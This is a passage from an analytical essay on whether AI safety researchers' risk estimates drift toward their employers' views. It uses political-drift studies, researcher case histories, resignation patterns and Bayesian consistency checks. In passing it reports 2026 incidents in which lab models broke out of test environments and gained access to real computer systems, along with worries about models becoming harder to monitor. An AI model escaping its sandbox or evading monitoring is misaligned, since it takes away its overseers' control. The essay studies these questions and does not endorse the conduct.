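| Chinoy and Koenen | Party, uncommitted in 2012 | 40% | 60% |
| Chinoy and Koenen | Party, already Democrat or Republican in 2012 | About 0% | About 100% |

(The last column for Chinoy and Koenen is the share due to selection, which includes employers' choices about whom to hire.)

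The two sets of percentages measure different things. Cantoni and Pons divided up the gap between states, whereas Chinoy and Koenen divided up the resemblance between workers and their coworkers, which was fairly weak to begin with. When an uncommitted person moved from a workplace with no Republicans to one where everybody was a Republican, their chance of registering as a Republican rose by only 5 percentage points after one to three years, or about 5% of the gap between the two workplaces.

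Risk estimates from MIRI and OpenAI respondents were 59 percentage points apart in Bensinger's 2021 survey. A researcher who moved from one to the other and closed 5% of that gap would shift by 3 points. The shift would be 17 points if the researcher closed 29% of the gap, which is the share of differences in Democratic registration attributed to states. The experiments on choices and assigned sides suggested gaps of between 7 and 22 points. None of this evidence makes it likely that drift explains most of the 59-point gap.

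However, the effect could be larger for AI risk. Safety researchers discuss the danger of AI as part of their job, whereas many employees don't know which party their coworkers support. Changing party also involves paperwork, so a registered Democrat can move a long way to the right before it appears in the records, while a researcher can revise a risk estimate at any time.

The difference between committed and uncommitted people seems more likely to apply to AI safety researchers. A researcher who has published a long argument for a risk estimate is a bit like a registered Democrat, and a new graduate who has never thought much about the question is like an uncommitted voter. If anyone's views change at work, the graduate's probably will.

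Age and time may also matter. Cantoni and Pons found that place explained more of the variation in turnout, and somewhat more of the variation in party, among younger voters. Chinoy, Cantoni, Pons and others studied people who moved as children and found that those who had spent longer in a county resembled it more. Growing up where peers were 10 points more likely to become Republicans made a person 4.7 points more likely to become one. This effect is much larger than that of a few years in a job, though it comes from childhood, when people have few fixed opinions.

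In the job study, people who changed jobs in 2017 already resembled their future coworkers in 2016 more than people who changed jobs later resembled theirs. This fits the experiments on early favourites. Chinoy and Koenen suggest that the dates on some profiles may be wrong, or that people had begun to adopt the politics of a workplace they hadn't joined yet. If the second explanation is right, some of what they count as selection is drift that began before the job change.

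### When the employer changes and the staff stay

Researchers can also separate the influence of the person from that of the employer by studying staff who stay while their employer changes. Stuckatz (2021), in *How the Workplace Affects Employee Political Contributions*, linked donations by employees of 12,737 American public companies to donations by the companies' political action committees, the funds through which companies support candidates. About 17% of employees' donations went to candidates whom their company's committee also supported. When a committee switched quickly from one party to the other, employees' donations shifted modestly in the same direction.

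Employees' donations matched their company's most closely for powerful, moderate politicians who could be useful to it. Stuckatz takes this as a sign that employees were investing in the company's interests more than expressing their own convictions. If that is right, much of the alignment involves no change of belief. A lab researcher could likewise give journalists a moderate risk estimate because it helps the company, while privately holding a much higher one.

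The study of chief executives found that employees gave three times as much money to candidates their chief executive supported as to other candidates. This pattern held when the chief executive changed, including through death or retirement, which the employees' politics can't have caused. An equivalent for AI safety would be a lab whose leadership suddenly became much more or less worried about AI. If the safety staff's estimates moved the same way within a year, and those at other labs didn't, sorting would be a poor explanation unless many of the staff had also been replaced.

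### Joe Carlsmith after Open Philanthropy

The AI field has no datasets like these, only a few well-known people who have said different things at different times. The field is also small, which makes such a dataset hard to build. Suppose that joining a lab lowers a researcher's estimate by 6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points across individuals. Detecting that drop reliably would take about 50 researchers who joined a lab, even if we knew exactly how much estimates had changed among those who didn't move.

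Among researchers who have changed employer, Carlsmith has the best-documented estimates. He joined Open Philanthropy at the start of 2019 and wrote a long report there on the danger of power-seeking AI systems. According to Longterm Wiki's *Carlsmith's Six-Premise Argument*, he first put the risk of an existential catastrophe from such systems at about 5% by 2070 and later raised it to more than 10%. When he announced his move to Anthropic in November 2025, he wrote that AI had a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. He added that writing out the most promising plan he knew of for building superintelligence safely had made him more pessimistic.

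His estimate was rising, or at least not falling, before he joined a lab, so growing optimism is unlikely to have led him there. He went because he thought he could help shape the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and because he wanted to see up close the dynamics he had been writing about. He chose his employer based on his theory of change, which was compatible with his high risk estimate.

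In his announcement, Carlsmith said he believed he was substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the typical person at Anthropic, so if working there moved his views closer to his colleagues', his risk estimate should fall. He noted that people absorb the views around them and that a lab can be an echo chamber. He planned to stay in touch with people who disagreed, and thought it lucky that he had published his main views before joining.

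Carlsmith declined to rule out learning something that would bring his views closer to those of his new colleagues. He saw no strong reason to distrust his future conclusions. This is sensible, since a promise never to be persuaded would prevent learning as well as rationalization. It also means that a lower estimate from him in 2028 wouldn't settle much by itself. We would need to know which arguments had persuaded him, and whether his former colleagues at Open Philanthropy also found them convincing.

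He has kept publishing since the move. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026) is the ninth essay in a series on alignment that he began before joining Anthropic. *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* (2026) records a talk he gave at Yale Law School in March 2026 about documents like the one he helped write for Claude. Both concern how to build AI systems well, and neither sets out to estimate the chance of catastrophe. People write about their work, so the change of subject is only weak evidence that his views have changed. To measure any change in his estimate, someone should ask him the 2070 question again, in the same words.

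### Evan Hubinger's 80% and 10%

Hubinger worked at MIRI before he joined Anthropic, where he now leads alignment science. In the 2023 forum discussion, a commenter wrote that Hubinger had been at 80% about a year earlier, probably while he was still at MIRI. Fortune (2026) reports that in September 2026 he put the chance that AI kills everyone at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade". These figures are not clear evidence that his estimate fell after he joined a lab, because the later one is a lower bound and covers only the next decade.

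That would be a mistake, because 80% is also greater than 10%. Hubinger gave only a minimum, so we don't know how far above it his estimate is.

The two figures also appear to be estimates of different things. The 2026 figure is for human extinction in the next ten years. The 80% is second-hand, and the comment doesn't include the question he was answering or the period it covered. Figures of this kind often include catastrophes that leave people alive but permanently powerless, and often have no deadline. Suppose Hubinger thinks there is an 80% chance that AI eventually causes some such catastrophe, a 50% chance that it would come within a decade if it came at all, and a 40% chance that one within the decade would kill everyone. The chance of extinction within the decade is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 16%. He could have said 80% in 2022 and "greater than 10 percent" in 2026 without changing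 his mind.

He may still have changed his estimate. An overall estimate of 20%, most of it extinction in the next few years, would also fit his 2026 statement, so we can't tell from the two figures whether his estimate fell by sixty points, rose, or stayed the same. The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* adds that he considers today's models low-risk and worries about future systems that repeatedly improve themselves. This doesn't settle the question, since he may have thought the same in 2022.

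Minimums like this are common. Other examples are Carlsmith's "more than 10%" and "double-digit" and Neel Nanda's "10% or more". Someone whose estimate went from 70% to 12%, or from 12% to 70%, could say "above 10%" the whole time. Researchers may prefer such phrases in order to be honest about how uncertain the number is, but the phrases hide almost any change that a new job could cause.

We also don't know which figure Hubinger would move towards if he were revising his estimate to fit his employer. An Anthropic employee in the 2023 discussion declined to give an official figure for the company and said that colleagues' views ranged from very pessimistic to optimistic. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, told readers in September 2026 that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Fortune.

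If senior staff have generally been at their lab longer, Marks's impression counts against the theory that years at a lab make people complacent, especially as early hires hold the most stock. But many early hires came from the AI safety community and were already worried when they joined, so sorting could produce the same pattern. Senior people may also feel freer to say they are worried. To choose between these explanations, we would need to know what senior staff thought when they were junior.

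There is even less evidence about other researchers who changed employer. The commenter who gave Hubinger's estimate as 80% said Daniel Kokotajlo's had been 65% about two years earlier and guessed that it had since risen. Kokotajlo had joined OpenAI in the meantime, so a rise would count against the idea that working at a lab always makes people less worried, but the rise is only the commenter's guess.

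Paul Christiano could become a better case. He once led alignment work at OpenAI, left, and joined its board in September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* quotes his view that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, they will permanently lose control of it, and that most people could then die. He doesn't say how likely people are to build it that way, so the statement can't be turned into a risk estimate. An estimate from his years outside OpenAI and a later answer to the same question from his time on the board would allow a rare comparison of one person's estimates before and after returning to a lab.

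### What people believe and what they state

Everything above treats a stated estimate as the one a person holds. A new job can change the first without touching the second.

The leader of an American air traffic controllers' union shows how sharply a role can affect public behaviour. Before becoming the union's president in 1997, he had never made a campaign contribution. As president he made them regularly. He left the post in 2000, went back to his old job, and stopped contributing. Drift predicts this pattern, including the reversal, but he probably contributed because it was part of the job, not because his interest in politics rose and fell.

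Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google in 2023 raises the same problem. He has since given a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction. Comparing his public statements from before and after he left would show a large jump in concern. Some of that jump must come from his new freedom to speak, since that was why he left. But Hinton also says he had recently become more worried because AI was improving faster than he had expected. Both changes came within months of each other, and we can't work out from his public statements how much each contributed.

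Joe Benton's move from Anthropic to METR is similarly ambiguous. Two weeks after leaving Anthropic, Benton wrote that humanity may not survive the arrival of AI agents smarter than any person. He had planned to explain his decision at some point, and did so that week because another researcher, Jacob Coxon, had just resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. The date of Benton's statement therefore doesn't show when he formed his view, and he may have believed all of it a year earlier.

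The new employer can also influence what a researcher says. If a researcher publicly puts the risk at 10% while at a lab, 30% after leaving and 45% after a year at a group that campaigns against AI, the first increase may come from speaking more candidly and the second from the incentives of the new job.

Before he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith tried to limit its influence on what he said publicly. He and the company agreed that he would need approval only for writing about his work there, and could otherwise publish freely as long as he made clear that he was speaking for himself. He would keep the communications staff informally updated about what he planned to write on AI. He admitted that informal pressure could still distort what he said, and that he might be too busy to write. If he could no longer write roughly what he wanted to, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave.

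Missing data makes changes in people's views hard to measure, even with good records. Cantoni and Pons could see a voter's party only if the voter had registered with one, and moving to a new state changes whether people register. When they allowed for this, they had to replace their single figure for how much of the gap in Democratic support movers closed with a range of about 24% to 60%. Researchers who stop giving risk estimates after joining a lab create the same problem, and it could be much worse because we don't know how many have stopped.

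Private surveys would help distinguish changes in what researchers believe from changes in what they say publicly. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leading figures in AI safety asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers was 25%. If the organisers asked the same people every year, recorded their employers and kept the answers confidential, they could compare each person's private and public estimates. Suppose a researcher's public estimate rose from 10% to 30% after they left a lab. If their private estimate had also risen, they would have changed their mind, but if it had been 30% all along, they would have gained the freedom to say so.

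## Who leaves, when, and what departures show

A researcher who resigns gives up money, colleagues and often a project they care about, so a resignation is harder to fake than a number given to a journalist. But people resign for many reasons besides a change in their risk estimate, and the public hears about only some resignations.

### What each explanation predicts

Suppose a lab employs 100 safety researchers and discloses that one of its models has broken out of a test environment. Suppose also that the news would lead a fair-minded person to raise their risk estimate by ten points, and that 12 of the 100 were within ten points of their switch point, the estimate at which, by their own theory of change, they should work elsewhere. If researchers choose employers by their risk estimates, about 12 should leave. They need to find other jobs and may want to finish their work, but most should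 be gone within several months.

If the researchers are rationalizing, very few will leave after a model escapes a test environment, and the others will find new reasons to stay. Someone who used to say that the lab's test environments were secure might now say that the escape proves how badly the lab needs people like them. The new reason might be true, and it is suspicious only because the same person would also have treated the opposite news as a reason to stay.

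A small number of departures doesn't establish rationalization, because perhaps nobody was near their switch point. Checking this requires knowing the switch points in advance. A new employee could write one down on the first day, such as "I will leave if I come to think the risk is above 40%." Someone who later says 50% and stays, without explaining what was wrong with the original switch point, looks much more like a rationalizer than someone who never set one.

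At an outside organisation, the test is reversed. After a year of good news about alignment, the estimates of some staff at a nonprofit that campaigns against AI development should drop below their switch points, and those staff should leave for a lab or a different cause. We would probably not hear about these departures, because few people would find it interesting that someone resigned after becoming less worried.

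### Leaving without a change of estimate

In the earlier model, a researcher values lab work at *k*·*p*(1 − *p*) and outside work at *c*·*p*, so the switch point is 1 − *c*/*k*. A researcher with an estimate of 0.3 who sets *k* at 100 and *c* at 50 values lab work at 21 and outside work at 15, and so stays at the lab.

Now suppose this researcher concludes that the lab's managers ignore the safety team. Lab work does less good than the researcher had thought, so *k* falls to 60, lab work is worth only 12.6, and the switch point drops from 0.5 to about 0.17. The researcher should leave, though their risk estimate is still 0.3.

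The same thing can happen in reverse. Suppose bad news raises the researcher's estimate from 0.3 to 0.6. With the original values, lab work is now worth 24 and outside work 30, so the researcher should leave. But if they decide that nobody can slow AI down and cut *c* from 50 to 10, outside work is worth only 6, and they can justify staying without lowering their risk estimate.

So a researcher who wants to keep a job can rationalize staying by deciding that leaving wouldn't help, without lowering their risk estimate.

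### Vesting dates and share sales

If money keeps researchers at a lab longer than they would otherwise stay, resignations should cluster just after their shares vest or the company lets them sell.

What a cluster of resignations means depends on how many people left before it. If two safety researchers normally resign each month, but one, one and zero resign in the three months before a share sale and six resign in the month after, then four fewer than usual left before the sale and four more than usual left after it. The whole cluster could be people who put off leaving for a few weeks to collect their money, as almost anybody would. If there had been no dip beforehand and ten people had left after the sale, it would look as though eight of them had been staying for the money for much longer, or had just become rich enough to stop working.

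Even then, a person who thinks the risk is 40% might reluctantly stay a year for the shares without lowering that estimate to justify staying. Bunched departures would show that money affects where people work, but not that it affects their risk estimates.

OpenAI shortened the wait before new employees' shares vest from 12 months to six in April 2025, and that December told staff it was ending the wait altogether, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Recent OpenAI recruits therefore have no vesting date to wait for, so it is more useful to compare resignations with the dates of share sales. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 could be a good test, because employees could sell only a small part of their holdings on the first day. If many safety researchers resign once they can sell the rest, but engineers who became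 just as rich do not, wealth alone would be a poor explanation for the resignations.

### How departures change an average

Departures can make a lab's safety researchers look less worried as a group even if nobody has changed their mind. For example, ten researchers might have risk estimates of 5, 5, 10, 10, 20, 20, 30, 30, 40 and 50%, which average 22%. If the two most worried resign, the average of the remaining eight is 16.25%.

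Suppose the two leavers join a nonprofit whose five researchers had an average estimate of 60%. The nonprofit's average falls to about 56%, so its staff also look less worried. Both organizations' averages have fallen, even though the average of all 15 people hasn't changed.

Departures can also hide a real change. If more bad news comes out and each of the eight researchers still at the lab raises their estimate by five points, the lab's average becomes 21.25%. Anyone comparing that with the original 22% would conclude that the researchers had become slightly less worried, even though everyone who stayed had become more worried.

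### The OpenAI departures of 2024

The blogger thezvi's *OpenAI* lists seven safety researchers who left OpenAI in the six months to May 2024: Ilya Sutskever, Jan Leike, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Pavel Izmailov, William Saunders, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ryan Lowe. Some of them may not have left by choice.

Saunders resigned on 15 February and answered "no comment" when people asked why. Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, resigned in April. He wrote that he had quit after "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI", according to Gizmodo's *Daniel Kokotajlo*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most things people can do.) Sutskever, a co-founder, and Leike left on 14 May. Together they had led the team working on how to control superintelligent AI. Getahun notes that Sutskever gave no reason, and that his position at the company had been uncertain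 since he tried to oust Sam Altman as chief executive. Leike joined Anthropic the same month.

These departures are hard to explain fully by risk estimates passing a switch point. Kokotajlo's reason for leaving concerned OpenAI's behaviour, which the model treats as a fall in *k*. A forum commenter had reported that Kokotajlo's risk estimate was 65% before he joined the company, and Alexander now gives it as about 80%. Both figures are second-hand and may be answers to different questions, but if the earlier one is even roughly right, a high estimate didn't keep him out of a lab. He seems to have been worried already when he joined, and to have lost faith in his employer by the time he left. Leike moved from one lab to another, so his departure can't have come from a belief that safety researchers should stay out of labs.

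### Daniel Kokotajlo's equity

After resigning, Kokotajlo then had to decide whether to sign OpenAI's exit papers, which included a *non-disparagement* clause (a promise never to criticise the company) and a ban on disclosing it. Employees who didn't sign within sixty days stood to lose shares that had already vested.

He refused. Time reported that the equity at stake was worth about $2 million. In a forum thread that simeon_c started to ask whether funders should compensate him, Kokotajlo said it was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. If both figures are right, losing it would have left the family with about $350,000 at most. He said he wanted to remain free to criticise OpenAI, though he wasn't yet sure what he wanted to say.

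He later described the decision in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He and his wife took legal advice and talked to friends, and the outcome was far from certain. One strong argument for signing was that he could criticise the company anyway, since it would never dare to sue him. He was also frightened, more than proved necessary, and worried about accidentally breaking the law. But he thought superintelligence would probably transform the world by the end of the decade, and he asked himself what he would rather have afterwards.

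Kokotajlo kept his shares, a much better outcome than he had expected. After Vox published the terms, OpenAI employees sided with him, and Altman said that the company had never enforced the clause and that he hadn't known about it. Quartz reports that OpenAI then announced it would drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from them, except where the promise was mutual.

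He lost nothing in the end, but the refusal is no weaker as evidence, because he believed at the time that he would lose the money. It is hard to see why someone who only pretended to expect a transformed world within a few years would do this. But he could have left OpenAI, signed and kept the equity, so he risked it to be able to speak freely, rather than to resign. The refusal is therefore good evidence that he was sincere, but very little evidence of whether his views came before the job.

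The exit agreement also affects how we should interpret the silence of others who left. Kokotajlo knows people who signed the papers on their last day without reading them all and may not have realised what they had promised. A researcher who left OpenAI in 2023 and said nothing might have had no complaints, or might have had several but signed the agreement.

### Jacob Coxon and Joe Benton

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems. Two Anthropic researchers then left: Benton in late August, and Jacob Coxon, who announced his resignation on 8 September.

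Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text. That work makes models more capable, so he wasn't a safety researcher in the usual sense. He had left OpenAI for Anthropic in search of a more cautious approach, then left the industry, according to The Brussels Times' *They're 'playing with our lives'* (2026). We would expect the move between labs from someone who chooses an employer by their worries. Coxon thought many people at OpenAI hadn't really grasped the stakes, while people at Anthropic understood them well but felt they had to win the race because nobody else would act responsibly.

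Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon resigned after four months at Anthropic, where employees' shares start to vest after six, so he did not wait for his shares to vest. Other researchers who resigned over safety had worked at their companies for years, and Mills presumes that their stock had vested. Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, so he could probably afford to resign more easily than most people. But those shares would presumably lose value if governments slowed AI development, so his warning is hard to explain by financial self-interest.

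The old studies of students and accountants found that people think best of an employer just after choosing it, yet Coxon quit during that period. He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with its rivals, but he worried about what the pressure to race would make it do later, and about models that were improving quickly while becoming harder to monitor. TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026) reports that he also thinks avoiding a catastrophe may require a temporary ban on making models more capable, a belief that gives him little reason to do pretraining research for any company, however careful.

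Benton went to METR, the nonprofit that had just investigated OpenAI's escaped agents. He argues that competition makes every lab spend too little on safety, and that a lab could lose control of its systems without the public ever finding out. He wants outsiders to be able to check. He thinks Anthropic has avoided an incident as bad as OpenAI's partly by luck. His reasons for moving are mostly about where he can do the most good, and he doesn't say that his risk estimate had risen.

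| Researcher | Left | Main reason given | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, April 2024 | Lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly | A nonprofit that forecasts the effects of AI |
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI, May 2024 | None at the time | Another AI company |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Disagreed with its leaders about priorities | Anthropic |
| Joe Benton | Anthropic, August 2026 | Outside checks on labs are too weak | METR |
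| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | Labs are racing to superintelligence | Left the industry |

Nobody in the table gave a higher risk estimate as the main reason for leaving. The 2026 departures came soon after bad news, as sorting predicts, but the dates are weak evidence. Benton must have arranged his new job before he left, perhaps before the worst of the news. Only two of the company's thousands of employees left publicly, which we would also expect if most of the staff had found reasons to stay.

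### Why worried people stay

The people who stayed at Anthropic don't seem to have convinced themselves that AI is safe. When Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with him about the danger. He added that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Hubinger still works there. Benton says that many of his former colleagues are terrified of what they are building.

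Coxon told Time that the atmosphere was one of "almost resignation", and that people had accepted that the race was happening. They thought the best they could do was keep their heads down and make their own work as safe as possible, even if there was a decent chance of everything spiralling out of control. In the model, these people have a high *p* and a very low *c*. Whether they are rationalizing depends on how they arrived at the low *c*.

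A researcher's belief that someone is bound to build advanced AI may have come before the job. A researcher who joined Anthropic in 2022 because they believed this, and thought careful people should be among the builders, is consistent if they say the same now. It would be more suspicious if a researcher joined because they thought the lab could make AI safe, stopped believing that, and only then concluded that the race was unstoppable.

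According to Benton, his colleagues believe that if they stop, less conscientious people will take their place, and that if they continue, they may take part in something terrible. Whether a researcher stays or leaves makes little difference if the next applicant would do the job nearly as well. Staying matters only if the replacement would be much worse, so a researcher who relies on this argument ought to have some idea of who the replacement would be.

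The fatalism also seems inconsistent with the July 2026 statement in which more than a thousand lab employees asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development, since the signers presumably don't think slowing down is hopeless. They could reply that governments can slow everyone at once, while one researcher quitting slows nobody. That position is reasonable, but it also lets people support a slowdown and keep their jobs.

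On 8 October 2026, Bengio, who has admitted to years of motivated reasoning about his own work, asked researchers who prioritize safety to leave the frontier labs. He concedes there are "real reasons to continue", above all that lab staff have far more information and resources than outsiders. But he thinks safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the companies' aim of releasing the next model. He rejects the arguments that America must reach self-improving AI before China and that each company must do so before its less moral rivals.

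Most of Bengio's readers already think the risk is high, so he barely argues that point and instead tries to persuade them that they are overrating *k* and underrating *c*. He also writes that he has never been more confident that we are on a path to AI that stays under human control, and credits the work of his nonprofit, LawZero. That belief is as convenient for a recruiter as fatalism is for someone who would rather not move.

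If lab researchers leave for LawZero over the next year, their departures will be weak evidence about their risk estimates. The appeal came with new jobs, and people who had long wanted to leave may have had nowhere to go before.

### The researchers OpenAI fired

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in the autumn of 2026. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported the dismissals on 2 October, and the company publicly defended its decision a week later.

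OpenAI and the three safety researchers it fired disagree about the reason. OpenAI says that an investigation found violations of its policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak says the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate its escaped agents. He says talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to make sure AI systems can still be monitored, and the researchers' letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

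Whoever is right, these three people didn't decide to leave, so they don't belong in a count of researchers whose estimates passed their switch points. If anything, they belong with the people who stayed, since they were worried about safety and still working at OpenAI when it removed them. In a tally of ten departures, counting three dismissals as voluntary would overstate the number of voluntary departures by more than 40%.

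If a company fires people who are more worried than average, the average risk estimate among its staff falls, just as it does when such people resign, but the employer has made the choice. Nobody has published risk estimates for the three, so we can't say which way their dismissal moved OpenAI's average. They also said they feared that communications about their dismissal had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly. If so, researchers who remain at OpenAI may state lower estimates than they hold, or stop stating any.

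Some departures are neither clearly voluntary nor clearly forced. Sutskever wasn't fired, but after trying and failing to remove the chief executive, he may not have had much of a role left.

### Are senior staff more worried?

Samuel Marks, speaking for himself and not for Anthropic, has said that more senior employees are more concerned. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of drift, in which everyone joins a lab with the same risk estimate and then lowers it by a few points a year.

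A slightly more complicated version survives. Suppose early employees arrived more worried than recent ones did, and every group then became less worried:

| Year of joining | Average estimate on arrival | Average estimate now | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 50% | 35% | −15 points |
| 2023 | 30% | 24% | −6 points |
| 2025 | 15% | 13% | −2 points |

In these invented figures, the longest-serving staff are the most concerned, exactly as Marks says, and they have also drifted the furthest.

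The senior people who remain are also a selected group, and departures could have left that group either calmer or more worried than the original one. If the most worried early employees have resigned, it is even more striking that those who stayed are still more concerned than the juniors. But perhaps the early employees who stopped worrying left to start companies or enjoy their money. Then those who stayed would look concerned even if most of the people who joined in 2021 had relaxed.

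Seniority isn't the same as length of service, since a lab can hire a professor straight into a senior job. Senior staff may also see more of the unreleased models and internal incident reports, so their concern could come from what they learned there. Marks reported an impression of how concerned people are rather than their risk estimates. To separate the effect of seniority from that of length of service, a lab could compare the estimates of people who joined in the same year and now hold jobs at different levels.

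### Quiet exits and the people who stayed

Coxon's announcement had more than 115 million views within two days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) points out that more senior people had given much the same warning at least four times since 2023, and far fewer people noticed. What the public knows about departures depends on who writes a statement and whether it happens to spread.

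Public departures can give a misleading impression of why researchers leave. Suppose 40 safety researchers leave a lab over three years. Eight publish warnings about extinction, and the other 32 leave quietly, apparently to look after children, start companies, take better-paid jobs or do work that interests them more. People who follow the news will probably think that safety researchers leave labs because they are frightened, though this may be true of as few as one in five. Counting only the published warnings could also understate how many were frightened, if many of the 32 kept quiet because they had signed agreements not to speak out or didn't want to hurt their friends.

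In August 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported Kokotajlo's estimate that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left in the past several months. If that is accurate, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that nearly everyone at a lab finds a reason to stay. But it is one former employee's estimate, and it depends on whom he counted as working on those risks. The departures also followed a failed attempt to remove the chief executive, so many of those people may have left because of what they had learned about OpenAI rather than about AI.

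A better count would start with everyone who held a safety job at a lab on a particular date and follow them all for two years, including those who moved to another team. It would separate resignations from dismissals, record where each person went, and compare the departure rate with that of the lab's other staff. If 30% of safety researchers left and so did 28% of engineers, there would be little for risk estimates to explain.

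Most importantly, a useful study of departures would include the researchers who stayed. If researchers had stated at the start their risk estimates and the level of risk at which they would change employers, we could count how many left when their estimates passed that threshold and how many changed the threshold instead.

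## Telling learning on the job from rationalization

Suppose reliable records show that a researcher's risk estimate fell from 40% to 20% over four years at a lab, while the estimates of similar people elsewhere barely changed. That is drift, but the researcher may have had good reasons for it, including evidence that nobody outside the lab has seen. Someone whose estimate rises at a nonprofit may also have good reasons, since colleagues there may know better than anyone how hopeful proposals fail.

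Outsiders usually can't check whether the evidence justified a revised estimate, because much of the evidence is confidential and experts disagree about the rest. But probability theory limits how an honest learner's estimates can change, whatever the evidence, and outsiders can test some of those limits using only the estimates.

### The direction of revisions

Someone who expects to put the risk at 20% next year, after seeing more evidence, already has a reason to say 20% today. To put this formally, let *p* be today's estimate and *E* a piece of evidence that may or may not turn up within the year:

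*p* = P(*E*) × P(disaster if *E*) + P(not *E*) × P(disaster if not *E*)

The right-hand side is the average of the two estimates the person might hold next year, weighted by how likely each is, so the expected change is zero.

In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Carlsmith applies this to GPT-6, which was then years away. Suppose someone thought there was an 80% chance that GPT-6 would be "scary smart", and would put the risk at 50% if it was and 10% if it wasn't. Their estimate should already have been 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 42%. If they said 10% in 2023 and jumped to 50% when the scary smart model arrived, their first estimate had failed to account for a model they already expected.

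Carlsmith had made a similar mistake. He originally estimated a 5% chance of disaster by 2070 and a 65% chance that people would build the relevant kind of advanced AI by then. Together, these figures implied only about an 8% chance of disaster if such systems arrived (0.05 / 0.65). On reflection, he expected to be far more frightened than that if they did, and he soon more than doubled his estimate. His colleagues might also have influenced him to raise it, since the four Open Philanthropy staff in Bensinger's survey averaged 0.35 on a related question. But the inconsistency would have been a reason to revise the estimate wherever he worked, and anyone can check the arithmetic.

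The rule is about the average change, though people often misread it as saying that the direction of a change should be unpredictable. Suppose a researcher's estimate is 10%, with an 80% chance of reassuring results that would lower it to 5% and a 20% chance of alarming results that would raise it to 30%. The expected estimate is still 10%, but the researcher's estimate will probably fall. If 100 researchers were in this position and each ran a separate experiment, about 80 would become less worried. An outsider who only counted how many became less worried would suspect rationalization. Averaging the changes across all the researchers, including any who had since resigned, would show that nothing was wrong.

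### When a whole group moves together

Real researchers share evidence. If all 100 read the same reassuring result, all their estimates fall, and so does the average. The rule still holds, because they had assigned an appropriate probability to an alarming result beforehand, but a single shared result isn't enough to check it.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys experts, members of the public and *superforecasters* (people with outstanding forecasting records). In summer 2025, and again in spring 2026, panellists rated how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade and 8 a technology of the century. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Both groups had watched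 the same nine months of rapid progress, so we would expect both averages to rise if people were learning. If a lab's staff all moved the same way in those months, they would deserve the same benefit of the doubt.

Some estimates also move in a predictable direction because a question about risk "within a decade" covers later years each time it is asked. Suppose a researcher thinks there is no danger before 2030 and then 2 percentage points of risk in each year of the 2030s. In 2025, the next ten years include five of those dangerous years, so the researcher says 10%. In 2027 they include seven, so the researcher says 14% without learning anything or changing any belief. A question with a fixed end date, such as Carlsmith's 2070, avoids this problem.

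Even with a fixed date, some reasonable people should expect to become more worried for a while. In an example Carlsmith borrows from Katja Grace, you are in a boat and 80% sure that there is a waterfall ahead. You think a waterfall would have a 10% chance of killing you, so your risk of death is 8%. If the river is safe, there will be a sign a mile on. You should expect to pass no sign and raise your estimate to 10%. Someone who thinks advanced AI is likely, but probably survivable, is in much the same position as the years pass without AI progress stalling. The expected rise is small, though, so if you passed no sign and your estimate rose to 50%, you would have to explain what else had changed.

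A drop in risk estimates that recurred with every year's recruits would be harder to explain as learning. Suppose people who joined a lab in each year from 2022 to 2025 lowered their estimates by an average of six points in their first year, whether the news about AI risk was good or bad. Someone joining in 2026 could look this up. A recruit who thought the earlier ones had learned something true should lower their own estimate before arriving, and one who thought they had given in to pressure should plan to resist it. Either way, a careful recruit would have no reason to lower their estimate another six points on the job, and if the 2026 group did so anyway, honest learning would be a poor explanation.

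Court watchers describe a similar pattern at the US Supreme Court, where justices appointed by Republican presidents tend to move left over their careers. One suggested reason is that they want to seem reasonable to their friends in Washington. A new conservative justice who knows this can ask, like the recruit, whether the others changed their views because they learned something or because they wanted their friends' approval.

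The answer matters because the rule applies only to people who trust their future judgment. Carlsmith gives the example of someone with a flying phobia who knows that, once on the plane, they will think a crash much more likely. That person shouldn't raise their estimate today. Jay Bailey similarly feared that a lab would persuade him alignment was easy. He expected his risk estimate to fall and thought the fall would be a mistake.

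### Newcomers at a lecture

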